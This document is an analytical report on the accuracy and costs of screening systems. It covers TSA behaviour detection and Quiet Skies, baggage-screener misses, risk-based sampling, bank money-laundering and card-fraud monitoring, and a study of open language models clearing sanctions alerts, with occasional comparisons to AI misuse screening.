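The officers worked in pairs and had about 30 seconds to assess each passenger in the queue. They had memorised a list of signs of stress, fear and deception, each worth a number of points, and added up the points in their heads. A passenger who passed one threshold went for questioning and a search, which took 13 minutes on average. If the passenger then passed a second threshold, the officers referred them to the police. TSA officials told GAO that they had used professional judgement to design the points system, and nobody tested it before the national launch. The psychologist Paul Ekman, whose research TSA cited in support of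 the programme, said it wasn't clear that the points could work in an airport.

GAO's analysis of the programme's records for May 2004 to August 2008 gave these totals.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers boarding at SPOT airports | About 2 billion |
| Referrals for questioning and a search | 151,943 |
| Referrals to police | 14,104 |
| Arrests | 1,083 |
| Arrests with a known link to terrorism | 0 |

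Of those arrested, 427 were in the country illegally, 209 had outstanding warrants, 166 had fraudulent documents and 125 had suspected drugs. Someone without immigration papers has good reason to be nervous near officials, so an officer can correctly spot nervousness and still learn nothing about terrorism. The Intercept (2015) obtained a log of referrals at one airport and quoted a former officer as saying, "That's why we started rounding up all the Mexicans". TSA also used arrests to measure the programme's performance, which gave officers a reason to look for people they could get arrested.

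### How many attackers could SPOT have caught?

SPOT had a very low false positive rate. It flagged about one boarding in 13,000, or 0.0076%, compared with 0.5% of harmless users for the AI classifier in the earlier example. But a screen that flags so few people can't catch many attackers unless it is extraordinarily good at choosing them. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

detection rate = share flagged × (precision / base rate)

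The last term is how many times likelier a flagged passenger is to be a real target than a passenger picked at random. The highest estimate in a DHS-commissioned study was 52. Multiplying 52 by 0.0076% gives a detection rate of about 0.4%, so even on that estimate SPOT missed more than 99% of its targets, partly because officers weren't watching every checkpoint all the time.

GAO also found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had travelled through SPOT airports at least 23 times. The SPOT database contained no names, so it couldn't show whether officers had flagged any of them. At the average referral rate, the chance of even one referral in 23 trips was about 0.2%. With a screen 52 times better than chance, it was about 9%. Not catching them is therefore weak evidence that the officers were bad at reading behaviour, and much better evidence that the programme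 was too small and too strict to find such people even if its methods worked.

Officers spent far more time watching passengers than passengers spent being checked after a referral. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals. At 13 minutes each, these took roughly 13,000 hours of passengers' time, or less than seven working years. About 2,200 officers spent two years making those referrals, or around 14 each per year. Lowering the threshold for referral would have made better use of the officers only if the behaviours they looked for indicated a threat.

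### The 2013 review and TSA's reply

By the end of fiscal year 2012 TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT. In November 2013 GAO recommended that TSA limit further funding until it had scientific evidence for the behavioural signs. GAO relied on four reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people correctly identify deception about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If an observer makes both kinds of error equally often, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 54/46, or about 1.2. One of the reviews found that police training made no difference, and another found that people tend to move less when they lie, although most people believe they move more.

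TSA's officers also varied in how often they referred passengers, from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work. At least 76 officers made no referrals in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than experience or performance scores did. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some signs were open to interpretation.

DHS rejected the recommendation and cited its own validation study. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports had screened 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT and 71,589 chosen at random. SPOT was 4 to 52 times better than random selection at finding "high-risk" passengers, depending on the outcome. The study included no terrorists, so it measured outcomes such as fraudulent documents, illegal items and arrests.

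Comparing a screen with random selection was the right idea, but the study did it badly:

- Local managers volunteered their airports and decided when and where to select passengers at random.
- Some officers made up their own methods. At one airport they called out a number that felt random, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger.
- Officers knew how each passenger had been selected, so they could have searched the random ones less carefully.
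- SPOT passengers started the second stage with enough points to have crossed the first threshold, while random passengers started at or near zero. Both needed the same total to go to the police, so SPOT passengers were likelier to meet an officer who could arrest them.

The last problem alone could have greatly inflated the figure for arrests. DHS also said that GAO had used different statistical techniques and reached misleading conclusions. GAO replied that it had repeated the contractor's analysis with the contractor's own methods before extending it. Both analyses found that some signs were associated with the outcomes (14 of 41 in the DHS study and 18 in GAO's larger sample), but GAO considered the underlying records too unreliable to prove anything.

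In a small study of a similar programme in another country, passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than randomly chosen passengers. When the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes, the difference disappeared, and they concluded that it mostly reflected profiling.

TSA then shortened its list of signs and looked for more evidence. In 2017 GAO checked all 178 sources that TSA cited and found that 175 gave no valid support for the signs. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of its 36 signs. According to GAO's testimony of June 2019, TSA abolished the separate job of behaviour detection officer in fiscal year 2017, but screeners trained in behaviour detection may still use it.

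### Quiet Skies

Quiet Skies, which TSA started in 2012, used travel patterns to flag people who were on no watchlist and had broken no law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020), airlines put a code on these travellers' boarding passes so that officers would give them extra screening. Air marshals also joined their flights and noted whether they fidgeted, sweated or stared. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program* dates the air marshals' part to 2018, the year The Boston Globe revealed the programme.

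Two years later, an audit by the department's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2020) found that TSA had no performance goals or measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 had kept people on the list long after TSA stopped considering them a risk. Some selected passengers went through without extra screening because airlines had left the code off their boarding passes.

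TSA's head, David Pekoske, replied that 58 people first monitored under Quiet Skies between 2014 and 2020 had later been added to the terrorist watchlist. He said this made those selected about 30 times likelier than a random passenger to be a real risk. A factor of 30 is respectable, but the base rate is tiny. If about 6,000 of 340 million Americans are on the watchlist, 30 times the average rate is about one person in 1,900. The measure is also partly circular, because air marshals' reports on a passenger could help persuade an agency to nominate that passenger for the list. And being on the list is weak evidence of danger, as the redress figures showed.

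TSA didn't tell people it had selected them, so they had nothing specific to contest. The best-known case is Tulsi Gabbard, a former member of Congress, who learned about her selection in 2024 from whistle-blowing air marshals.

Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the Quiet Skies programme in June 2025. According to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, her department said that it cost $200 million a year, had never stopped an attack, and had been used to target political opponents. The House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for documents about the alleged politicisation. Senator Rand Paul's office said that agencies had watchlisted 12 Americans merely for removing a face mask on a plane. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), Bennie Thompson,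 the committee's senior Democrat, said that Noem was lying.

Attacks on aircraft are so rare that a very good screen could easily have gone 13 years without stopping one, so the fact that the programme never stopped an attack is a poor argument against it on its own. The auditors' better argument is that TSA spent the money without collecting the evidence that would have shown whether the programme worked.

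### Why reviewers miss rare targets

Staff who check X-ray images of bags look for objects rather than moods, but those objects almost never appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

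Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest two causes. People who rarely find a target give up on each image sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report one. In the second case, the reviewer's threshold for reporting rises without any decision by the employer, which reduces false positives as well as detections.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought many misses of rare targets were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections, but with more realistic luggage, and volunteers still missed many rare targets.

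Professional screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained TSA screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did, and real threats are far rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items. Players found about 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only about 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The exact figures don't carry over to airports, because players are untrained and their misses have no real consequences.

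The usual remedy is to add fake targets. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted the fake. For a screener who sees 200 bags an hour, four fakes an hour raise the share of bags with a target to 2%. In the 2013 experiment, screeners were better at detecting rare threats after they had checked a short run of bags, half of which held a threat, and received feedback.

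The improvement came at least partly from a lower threshold for stopping bags, so screeners who expect more targets also stop more harmless ones. Screeners may also learn to recognise the fake images, so the software needs a large, changing stock of them.

Fatigue and boredom don't fully explain the misses either, and telling people to concentrate is unlikely to prevent them. Anyone who reviews the output of a screen with low precision faces the same problem. If reviewers missed 30% of the 99 attackers whom the AI classifier flagged in the earlier example, they would wrongly clear about 30. A provider could mix test cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue, which would also measure how many attackers they miss.

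### Checking people in proportion to the square root of risk

When officers can fully check only a few people, concentrating on those with the highest estimated risk can waste most of their effort on repeatedly checking the same harmless people, as Press (2009) showed in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors*.

Suppose one person in a population is an attacker, and the probability that it is person *i* is pᵢ. Officers choose people to check at random, picking person *i* with probability qᵢ each time, and keep no memory of whom they have cleared. If the attacker is person *i*, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so over all the possibilities

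average number of checks = sum of pᵢ/qᵢ

If everyone is chosen equally often, every qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is N. If people are chosen in proportion to risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the sum is also N. Profiling in proportion to risk therefore does no better than ignoring risk. The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so someone nine times as risky would be checked three times as often.

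If 100 of 1,000 people are each nine times as likely to be the attacker as each of the other 900, the attacker is equally likely to be in either group.

| Rule | Share of checks on the high-risk group | Average checks to find the attacker | Checks on each harmless high-risk person | Checks on each harmless low-risk person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
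| Square root of risk | 25% | 800 | 2 | 0.7 |

Compared with proportional profiling, the square-root rule finds the attacker with a fifth fewer checks, and harmless people in the high-risk group face 60% fewer checks. Checking only the high-risk group would miss the attacker half the time, no matter how many checks were made.

The square-root rule is also safer if the risk estimates are wrong. If the two groups are in fact equally risky, it takes 1,120 checks on average, 12% more than using no profile. Checking in proportion to the supposed risk takes 1,640, which is 64% more. The rule's greater safety is a serious advantage because the evidence behind SPOT's signs is weak.

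Press's result assumes that officers don't remember whom they have cleared. If they did, and checked the high-risk group first, they would find the attacker after about 300 checks. Airports can't rely on memory, though, because a clean search last month is little evidence of what is in today's bag. The model also assumes that a check always works and that the attacker keeps coming back until found, but a suicide bomber needs to get through only once. If each person passes only once and officers can check a fixed number of people, checking the riskiest first catches the most attackers, provided that the risk estimates are right and attackers can't change how risky they look.

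That last condition often fails, which is another reason to keep checking low-risk people. If the profile is fixed, an organised group can work out which kind of member to send. If everyone is subject to random checks, attackers can't count on any kind of person being exempt.

### Trusted-traveller lanes

Trusted-traveller programmes identify low-risk passengers and spend less time searching them, instead of looking for risky ones. TSA PreCheck, which opened in 2011, gives a quicker search to members, who pay a fee, give their fingerprints and pass a background check. Members made up about 4% of travellers in its first few years, and the programme had grown to more than 20 million members by 2024. Members' advantage shrank in July 2025, when TSA let all passengers keep their shoes on.

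Whether the lanes improve security depends on how often attackers get into them. Suppose 30% of passengers use the fast lane and each takes half the usual staff time. Staff can then spend about 21% more time on each of the other passengers. If this raises detection in the ordinary lanes from 60% to 66%, while detection in the fast lane falls to 40%, more attackers are caught overall if fewer than about 23% of them get into the fast lane. If attackers got in as often as harmless passengers do, overall detection would fall to about 58%. Verified access to AI models involves the same trade-off between better detection among other users and worse detection among verified ones.

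Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2012), at the research organisation RAND, modelled attackers who try to join such a programme. They found that these attempts reduce the security benefit but don't always eliminate it.

The common objection to background checks is that a clean record is weak evidence, because an attacker with no criminal past will pass. To shorten queues, TSA also sent some non-members who had not had a background check to the fast lane, after screening by behaviour detection officers or explosives-sniffing dogs. GAO warned in 2015 that TSA had not tested whether this was secure. That year the department's inspector general reported that a convicted felon who had once belonged to a domestic terrorist group had gone through a PreCheck lane. An officer recognised the traveller, but a supervisor said to let them through.

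A third objection is that trusted lanes are unfair, because the fee and paperwork favour frequent flyers, and travellers who can't afford the fee or have an old conviction stay in the slower lanes. From October 2015 to February 2018, TSA received 3,663 complaints alleging civil rights or civil liberties violations, mostly about screening, and 2,251 of them alleged discrimination or profiling. The complaints cover all passengers and all kinds of screening, and they are allegations, so they don't show whether trusted lanes made the burden of screening less equal.

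### Attackers who changed methods

The United States began screening all airline passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, estimated that without the screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings of American aircraft between 1973 and 1976, when there were actually 11. Very few passengers were hijackers, so nearly all the metal that set off the detectors must have belonged to harmless people. But each false alarm took only seconds to resolve, and the screening also deterred potential hijackers.

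Some attackers responded to new security measures by switching to other kinds of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 and estimated how they changed after governments introduced new measures. Its model allowed each kind of attack to affect the others. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but were followed by more hostage-taking of kinds the detectors didn't protect against. Fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but led to more assassinations.

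Metal detectors were introduced all at once, so other changes at about the same time could account for part of the estimated effect. In February 1973, for example, the US and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which closed a favourite destination. Counts of incidents also don't measure harm. A hostage-taking on the ground might kill more or fewer people than a hijacking, so the counts alone can't show how much displacement of attacks reduces the benefit of a check. Still, some of the prevented hijackings were probably replaced by other attacks.

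### Passengers who drove instead

Security checks can also deter harmless people from flying. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required airports to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, used the different dates on which airports introduced the screening to separate its effect from the general fear of flying. They found that it reduced passenger numbers by about 6% overall and about 9% on flights from the 50 busiest airports. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones, the other big change, had little effect.

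Many of those people drove, which is much more dangerous per mile than flying. The same economists estimated that baggage screening led to about 130 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002. If that rate had lasted a year, it would have meant about 520 deaths, and the screening would have had to prevent the loss of about three airliners carrying 170 people each to offset them. The rate probably fell as the queues got shorter.

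*Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009) estimated that the wider effect of the attacks, including fear as well as inconvenience, was 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in total. This figure is less certain because it depends on predicting how many people would have died on the roads anyway, and a small error in predicting a national total of more than 40,000 deaths a year would change the estimate considerably. Su and colleagues (2009) re-examined the data behind an earlier estimate of this kind and found no significant national increase in either driving or deaths. They found more deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents involving drink or drugs, and suggested that stress near the attacks had made people drive worse.

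The baggage study is the more useful of the two for judging a screening system because it isolates the effect of the check itself. The people it counts were never flagged, so false positive rates and appeal statistics don't include them.

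## Bank screening for money laundering and card fraud

Banks monitor accounts for money laundering, which means passing off the proceeds of crime as legitimate income, and they screen card payments for fraud. When a bank misjudges a card payment, the customer usually complains within weeks, and the bank can work out what the mistake cost. It seldom finds out when it has misjudged a suspected launderer, just as airports almost never learn whether a passenger they flagged was dangerous.

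### From alert to report

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) describes how banks decide what to report. A monitoring system, which is manual at some small banks and fully automated at large ones, raises an alert. An analyst either dismisses the alert or gathers more information and opens a case. A more senior reviewer then decides whether the case justifies a suspicious activity report. If the activity continues, the bank must report it again every 90 days.

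Official figures cover only the later stages of screening. FinCEN lacked the data to estimate the cost of running the software and reviewing alerts. For its figures on cases, it relied on a survey of 13 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, which found that 42% of cases led to a report. At that rate, financial companies reviewed about 5.6 million cases in 2019 and filed no report on 3.2 million of them.

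The figures for alerts are rougher. An undated paper published by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, estimates that 70% to 95% of alerts are false positives, that 2% to 10% lead to a report, and that less than 10% of reports are of immediate use to the police. At those rates, 1,000 alerts would produce 20 to 100 reports, of which the police could use fewer than ten straight away.

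A "false positive" here is an alert that an analyst dismissed, so the term covers alerts about launderers with convincing stories as well as alerts about shopkeepers whose sales really did rise.

### What the police do with the reports

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier (FinCEN, 2026). Banks and credit unions file a little over half of them, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), and most of the rest come from other businesses such as money-transfer firms. The UK's National Crime Agency received about 870,000 in the year to March 2024, or about 13 per 1,000 people, close to the American rate of 14.

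FinCEN also received 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must file whether or not anything looks wrong. Most of its figures on how investigators use reports combine these cash reports with suspicious activity reports.

| Use of reports, fiscal year 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigations by the tax agency (IRS) that began with a report | 11.7% |
| IRS criminal investigations whose main subject had at least one report on file | 88.6% |
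| Active FBI investigations of complex financial crime linked to reports | 38.8% |
| Active FBI investigations of international terrorism linked to reports | 15.1% |
| People the FBI arrested who were tied to a report | 5,957 |

IRS investigators seem to use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) estimates that the IRS opened about 2,600 criminal investigations in the year and that about 275 began with a report of some kind. The 275 figure actually covers only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, about one for every 17,500 such reports. Including those that began with cash reports brings the total to about 308. Anthony concludes that the government should have to get a warrant for this information.

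The IRS is one of 464 agencies that can search the database, so this ratio understates the reports' value. Anthony also divided the FBI's arrests by all 28.7 million reports to get a success rate of 0.02%. Most of those reports are routine cash forms filed without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Counting only suspicious activity reports is fairer and gives about 0.12%. Neither figure is a true precision, because several reports can concern the same arrest and a correct report may never lead to an arrest.

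FinCEN's figures allow another rough check. Across five FBI programmes, about 8,300 people under investigation appeared in about 20,100 suspicious activity reports, or one in every 240 filed. Other agencies were presumably interested in some of the rest, but probably not in most of them.

Most of the evidence that the reports are useful comes from surveys of the people who use them. Of about 1,400 people who answered FinCEN's survey, 91% found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. An earlier GAO survey found that 72% of respondents in federal law enforcement had used the reports to find new suspects or expand investigations, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020).

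Almost none of this reaches the bank that filed the report. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks. GAO's earlier *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reported that banks had told auditors they wanted more feedback. GAO also found that 21 of the 50 largest American police departments had no direct access to the database of reports, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*.

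### Why banks report so much

FinCEN estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) that each suspicious activity report takes about two hours. The 4.4 million reports filed in 2022 cost $327 million, or about $75 each. This figure excludes monitoring software and the review of alerts, where most false positives occur.

A fuller GAO audit estimated that complying with the anti-laundering law cost about 2% of operating expenses for the three smallest banks in its sample and under 1% for the three largest. Checking customers' identities and reporting their activity each accounted for more than a quarter of the total. Anthony uses a much larger figure, $59 billion a year for the whole industry, but it comes from a survey by a company that sells compliance products.

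A bank that fails to report can pay far more than $75. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank, for failures in its monitoring. American law protects banks that do report from customers' lawsuits over those reports. In Britain, bank staff who don't report a customer they have reasonable grounds to suspect can go to prison for up to five years. American Banker reported that regulators cited about 23% of US banks for violations each year between 2015 and 2018, mostly on technical points.

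Suppose a bank expects a missed launderer to cost it $1 million in fines and legal fees. By the rule for when a flag is worth it, the bank saves money on average by reporting any customer whose chance of laundering is above about one in 13,000. Nearly all reports would then be about harmless people. This calculation also leaves out the harm to the customer, whose name goes into a database that government users searched 63.9 million times in 2025.

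### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US government is trying to reduce this pressure. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN had estimated the cost of that paperwork at $39 million in 2019.

The larger change is a rule proposed in April 2026. According to FinCEN's summary (2026), banks could move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The rule was still a proposal in October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

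Other changes concern what banks collect:

- On 19 November, FinCEN proposed that banks stop checking who owns an existing business customer each time it opens another account. There are about 5.5 million such openings by companies a year, according to Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, an investors' newsletter. The administration had already dropped most of the separate duty on companies to report their owners to the government, as Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, noted, so the banks' first check now matters more.
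- FinCEN withdrew a 2020 plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border transfers, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported.
- The $10,000 limit for cash reports dates from the early 1970s and would be more than $70,000 in today's money. Banks filed about 167 million of these reports in ten years, and GAO suggested raising the limit because investigators never use many of them.

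Raising the cash limit is probably the safest of these changes, because investigators' searches show which reports they use. The April proposal is harder to judge because nobody can measure its effects. It would reduce what a bank expects to pay for missing a launderer, so banks should report fewer harmless customers but also fewer launderers. According to FinCEN's proposed rule (2026), Congress wanted more routine feedback between police and banks when it reformed the law in 2020, but lighter enforcement doesn't help banks learn which of their reports were right.

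### How card fraud models learn from mistakes

Banks can tune a card-fraud model much more easily.

| | Card fraud | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices a miss | The cardholder, on a statement | Usually nobody, unless police investigate for another reason |
| Who notices a false positive | The customer, when the payment fails | Usually nobody, because the bank can't tell the customer about the report |
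| When the bank learns | Within weeks | Rarely |
| Cost to the bank of a miss | The amount stolen | Perhaps a large fine, years later |
| Cost to the bank of a false positive | A lost fee, and perhaps a customer | About $75 of paperwork, plus the review |

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, used this feedback to improve on a fraud model at BBVA, a large Spanish bank. The bank gave them three years of data on 900 million transactions, of which about 123,000, or one in 7,400, were fraudulent. The fraudulent transactions were identified from fraud reports, although about 9% of the card-number frauds couldn't be matched to a transaction.

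The bank's existing model relied mostly on each payment's own details, such as the amount and the type of terminal. The researchers added measures of the card's history, so that their model could detect, for example, a payment at an hour when the customer never shops. They generated over 200 of these measures automatically, trained a model on them, and tested it on 1.85 million transactions not used in training.

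| Model | False positives | Frauds missed | Value of missed fraud | Total cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing model | 289,124 | 4,741 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New model, tuned for precision | 53,592 | 5,247 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
| New model, tuned for money | 133,254 | 4,729 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

When the new model was tuned for precision, it had four fifths fewer false positives than BBVA's, but it cost the bank more because the frauds it missed were large. The researchers then multiplied each payment's fraud score by its amount before setting the threshold. The model now wrongly flagged more harmless payments, but it still had 54% fewer false positives than BBVA's and missed about as many frauds. The total cost fell by 43%. The researchers could only discover this because they knew what each mistake had cost.

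The cost estimates covered only the bank's losses. They were based on the assumption that half of wrongly declined payments would be lost, along with the bank's 1.75% fee on them. Wrongly declining a €100 payment therefore cost the bank about 88 cents, compared with €100 for missing a fraud of the same size. At those costs, the bank saves money on average by declining any payment with more than about a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent. A shop that loses the sale, or a traveller who can't pay for a hotel, would want a much higher threshold.

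These wider costs may be large. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 industry report which estimated that false declines blocked $118 billion of sales, compared with $9 billion of card fraud. The report also found that about one in six cardholders had a valid payment declined in the previous year, and that 32% of people whose card was declined stopped shopping with that merchant. The $118 billion overstates the loss, since some customers pay another way.

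The test was also easier than screening normal payments, because every card in it had suffered at least one fraud and about one transaction in 43 was fraudulent. The new model wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless transactions. If it did that across all of BBVA's transactions, there would be about 600 false positives for each fraud caught. The real ratio would probably be much lower, because transactions on a card with no fraud are more predictable, but the researchers hadn't yet run the model on live payments.

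### What has changed since

The most useful change since then has probably been in how banks respond to a flag. European rules now require customers to confirm most online card payments, typically in a banking app, so banks needn't decline a doubtful payment. A false positive then takes the customer a few seconds to clear, and their answer gives the bank new evidence. Models have improved too. The payments company Stripe said in 2025 that a new model had raised its detection of attacks in which criminals test stolen card numbers on large businesses from 59% to 97%. Those figures are the company's own, and they don't show whether fewer honest customers have their payments declined.

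Some criminals now persuade account holders to make the payment themselves, so a check that asks them to confirm it doesn't stop the fraud. British customers lost about £450 million to such scams in 2024. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 each, and the bank that received the money pays half.

Under that rule, the bank that received the money now gets a bill soon after a victim complains, so it can count the frauds it missed and calculate their cost. The receiving account usually belongs to a criminal or to a "money mule" who passes the money on. Banks never had such a measure for laundering, because it depends on a victim noticing the crime and complaining, which doesn't happen when a drug dealer deposits cash.

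Without such feedback, a bank can only check a laundering model against the judgement of its own analysts. In 2023, HSBC and Google reported that a new model found two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60% fewer alerts. Fewer alerts save staff time, but the bank's investigators decide what counts as suspicious, so a model could score well while repeating their mistakes. Some banks also have analysts review a sample of transactions just below the alert threshold. This finds some missed cases, but only those that an analyst can recognise.

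Like banks, AI companies are more likely to find out about some kinds of misuse than others. If someone opens an account with a stolen card, the company will find out when the card's owner disputes the charge, but it may never hear about someone who got help with a weapon.

### Language models and sanctions alerts

Banks also check customers' names against sanctions lists of people and companies they must not serve. This is the same name-matching problem as at airports, and nearly all the alerts are false. A first analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the list and either clears the alert or sends it to an investigator.

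In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested whether open-weight language models could do the first analyst's job. The watchlist came from the public UK and EU sanctions lists, and the 12,200 customer records were invented. Some records were for listed people, with their names spelled as a Turkish bank might record them. Others were for namesakes with a different date of birth, or for people with the same date of birth as a listed person and a similar family name. Huyut compared three models with a simple rule based on the same written policy. The rule cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

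| | Wrongly alerted customers sent to an investigator | Listed people cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 18.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek model | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen model | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma model | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Google's Gemma escalated 7 of 1,653 wrongly flagged customers, compared with 298 for the rule. The rule couldn't judge names, so it escalated everyone who had a similar name to a listed person and the same date of birth.

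The last column is misleading because of a bug that Huyut found after the analysis. The program that invented the customers had given 21 listed people a date of birth that conflicted with the list, so the rule correctly cleared them. Without those cases, the rule missed nobody and the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%. Huyut had decided in advance to count a model as safe if its miss rate was convincingly less than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models met that standard only when the faulty cases were included.

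Whether Gemma's trade-off is worthwhile depends on the base rate. In the corrected test, it spared 291 harmless customers and cleared 17 listed people whom the rule would have caught, or about 17 customers spared for each extra miss. Real banks have far fewer true matches. If there were one true match for every 10,000 wrongly alerted customers, Gemma would spare about 114,000 customers for each extra miss. At £10 an investigation, that would save over £1 million for each listed person let through. A bank might accept that, but a regulator probably wouldn't.

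Each model made different mistakes. DeepSeek's model treated small differences in dates as conflicts, despite instructions in the policy not to. Most of Gemma's mistakes were treating reordered or mistyped names as different names. Qwen's model often described the match correctly but then cleared the alert. Huyut suggests having a rule compare the dates and a model judge only the names, with people checking a sample of the alerts that the model clears.

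The name search that raised the alerts missed more listed customers than any model cleared. It missed 83 of the 1,200, about five times as many as Gemma cleared, and found only 69% of those whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling.

### Closed accounts

A customer can lose a bank account over reports of suspicious activity that never interest the police. American examiners expect banks to have a policy on when repeated reports should lead to closure. About 15% of the reports filed in 2019 were repeats about continuing activity. Repeats are weak evidence of wrongdoing because the same innocent behavior can trigger each one. A restaurant that takes a lot of cash will look just as suspicious every 90 days, and a programmer's legitimate work can get an AI account flagged repeatedly in the same way.

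British banks told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that they dropped about 343,000 customers over financial crime concerns in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17. Those figures don't show how many were innocent. A parliamentary committee found that major banks closed over 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total, but that count includes closures for any reason. The US publishes no comparable count.

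Account closures became a political scandal in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage, partly because of his views. The regulator's review that autumn found no evidence that banks were closing accounts mainly because of customers' politics. The usual reasons were inactivity and concerns about financial crime.

Customers who lose an account over a report can't find out about the report, because American and British law forbid a bank to reveal that it has filed one. In Britain, an employee who tips off a customer risks two years in prison. The ban is meant to stop a launderer from moving the money before the police act. American regulators have clarified that a bank may discuss suspected fraud with the customer as long as it doesn't reveal the report, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. A bank can therefore ask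 what a payment was for and give honest customers a chance to explain, as DNA suppliers do when they put an order on hold.

As with the No Fly List, secrecy is harder to justify once the bank has turned the customer away, and harder still for the many reports that no investigator ever follows up. A legislature could let the secrecy expire after some years unless the police asked for an extension, but a bank would then have to worry about angry customers each time it filed a report.

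In Britain, a customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can look at evidence in confidence. The ombudsman received about 3,900 complaints about closures in 2023–24, 44% more than the year before. That is roughly 1% of the number of customers dropped over financial crime in 2021–22. A larger share of users appeal against Anthropic's bans, but a complaint to the ombudsman is a second appeal. The ombudsman mostly considers whether the bank followed its own terms and gave proper notice, because a bank is largely free to choose its customers. Customers who win usually get compensation for how the bank treated them rather than their account back.

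The ombudsman can do more about fraud markers, which it can tell a bank to remove if the evidence is too weak. British banks record these markers in a shared database, run by Cifas, of people they believe have committed fraud or let others misuse their accounts. A marker normally lasts six years and can lead other banks to refuse the person. For someone who was tricked into lending an account, removing the marker therefore matters more than getting the old account back.

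Newer rules help some customers more than others:

- For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, British banks generally have to give 90 days' notice of closure and a specific reason. There are exceptions for suspected serious crime, so people whom a laundering screen has wrongly flagged may get the least protection.
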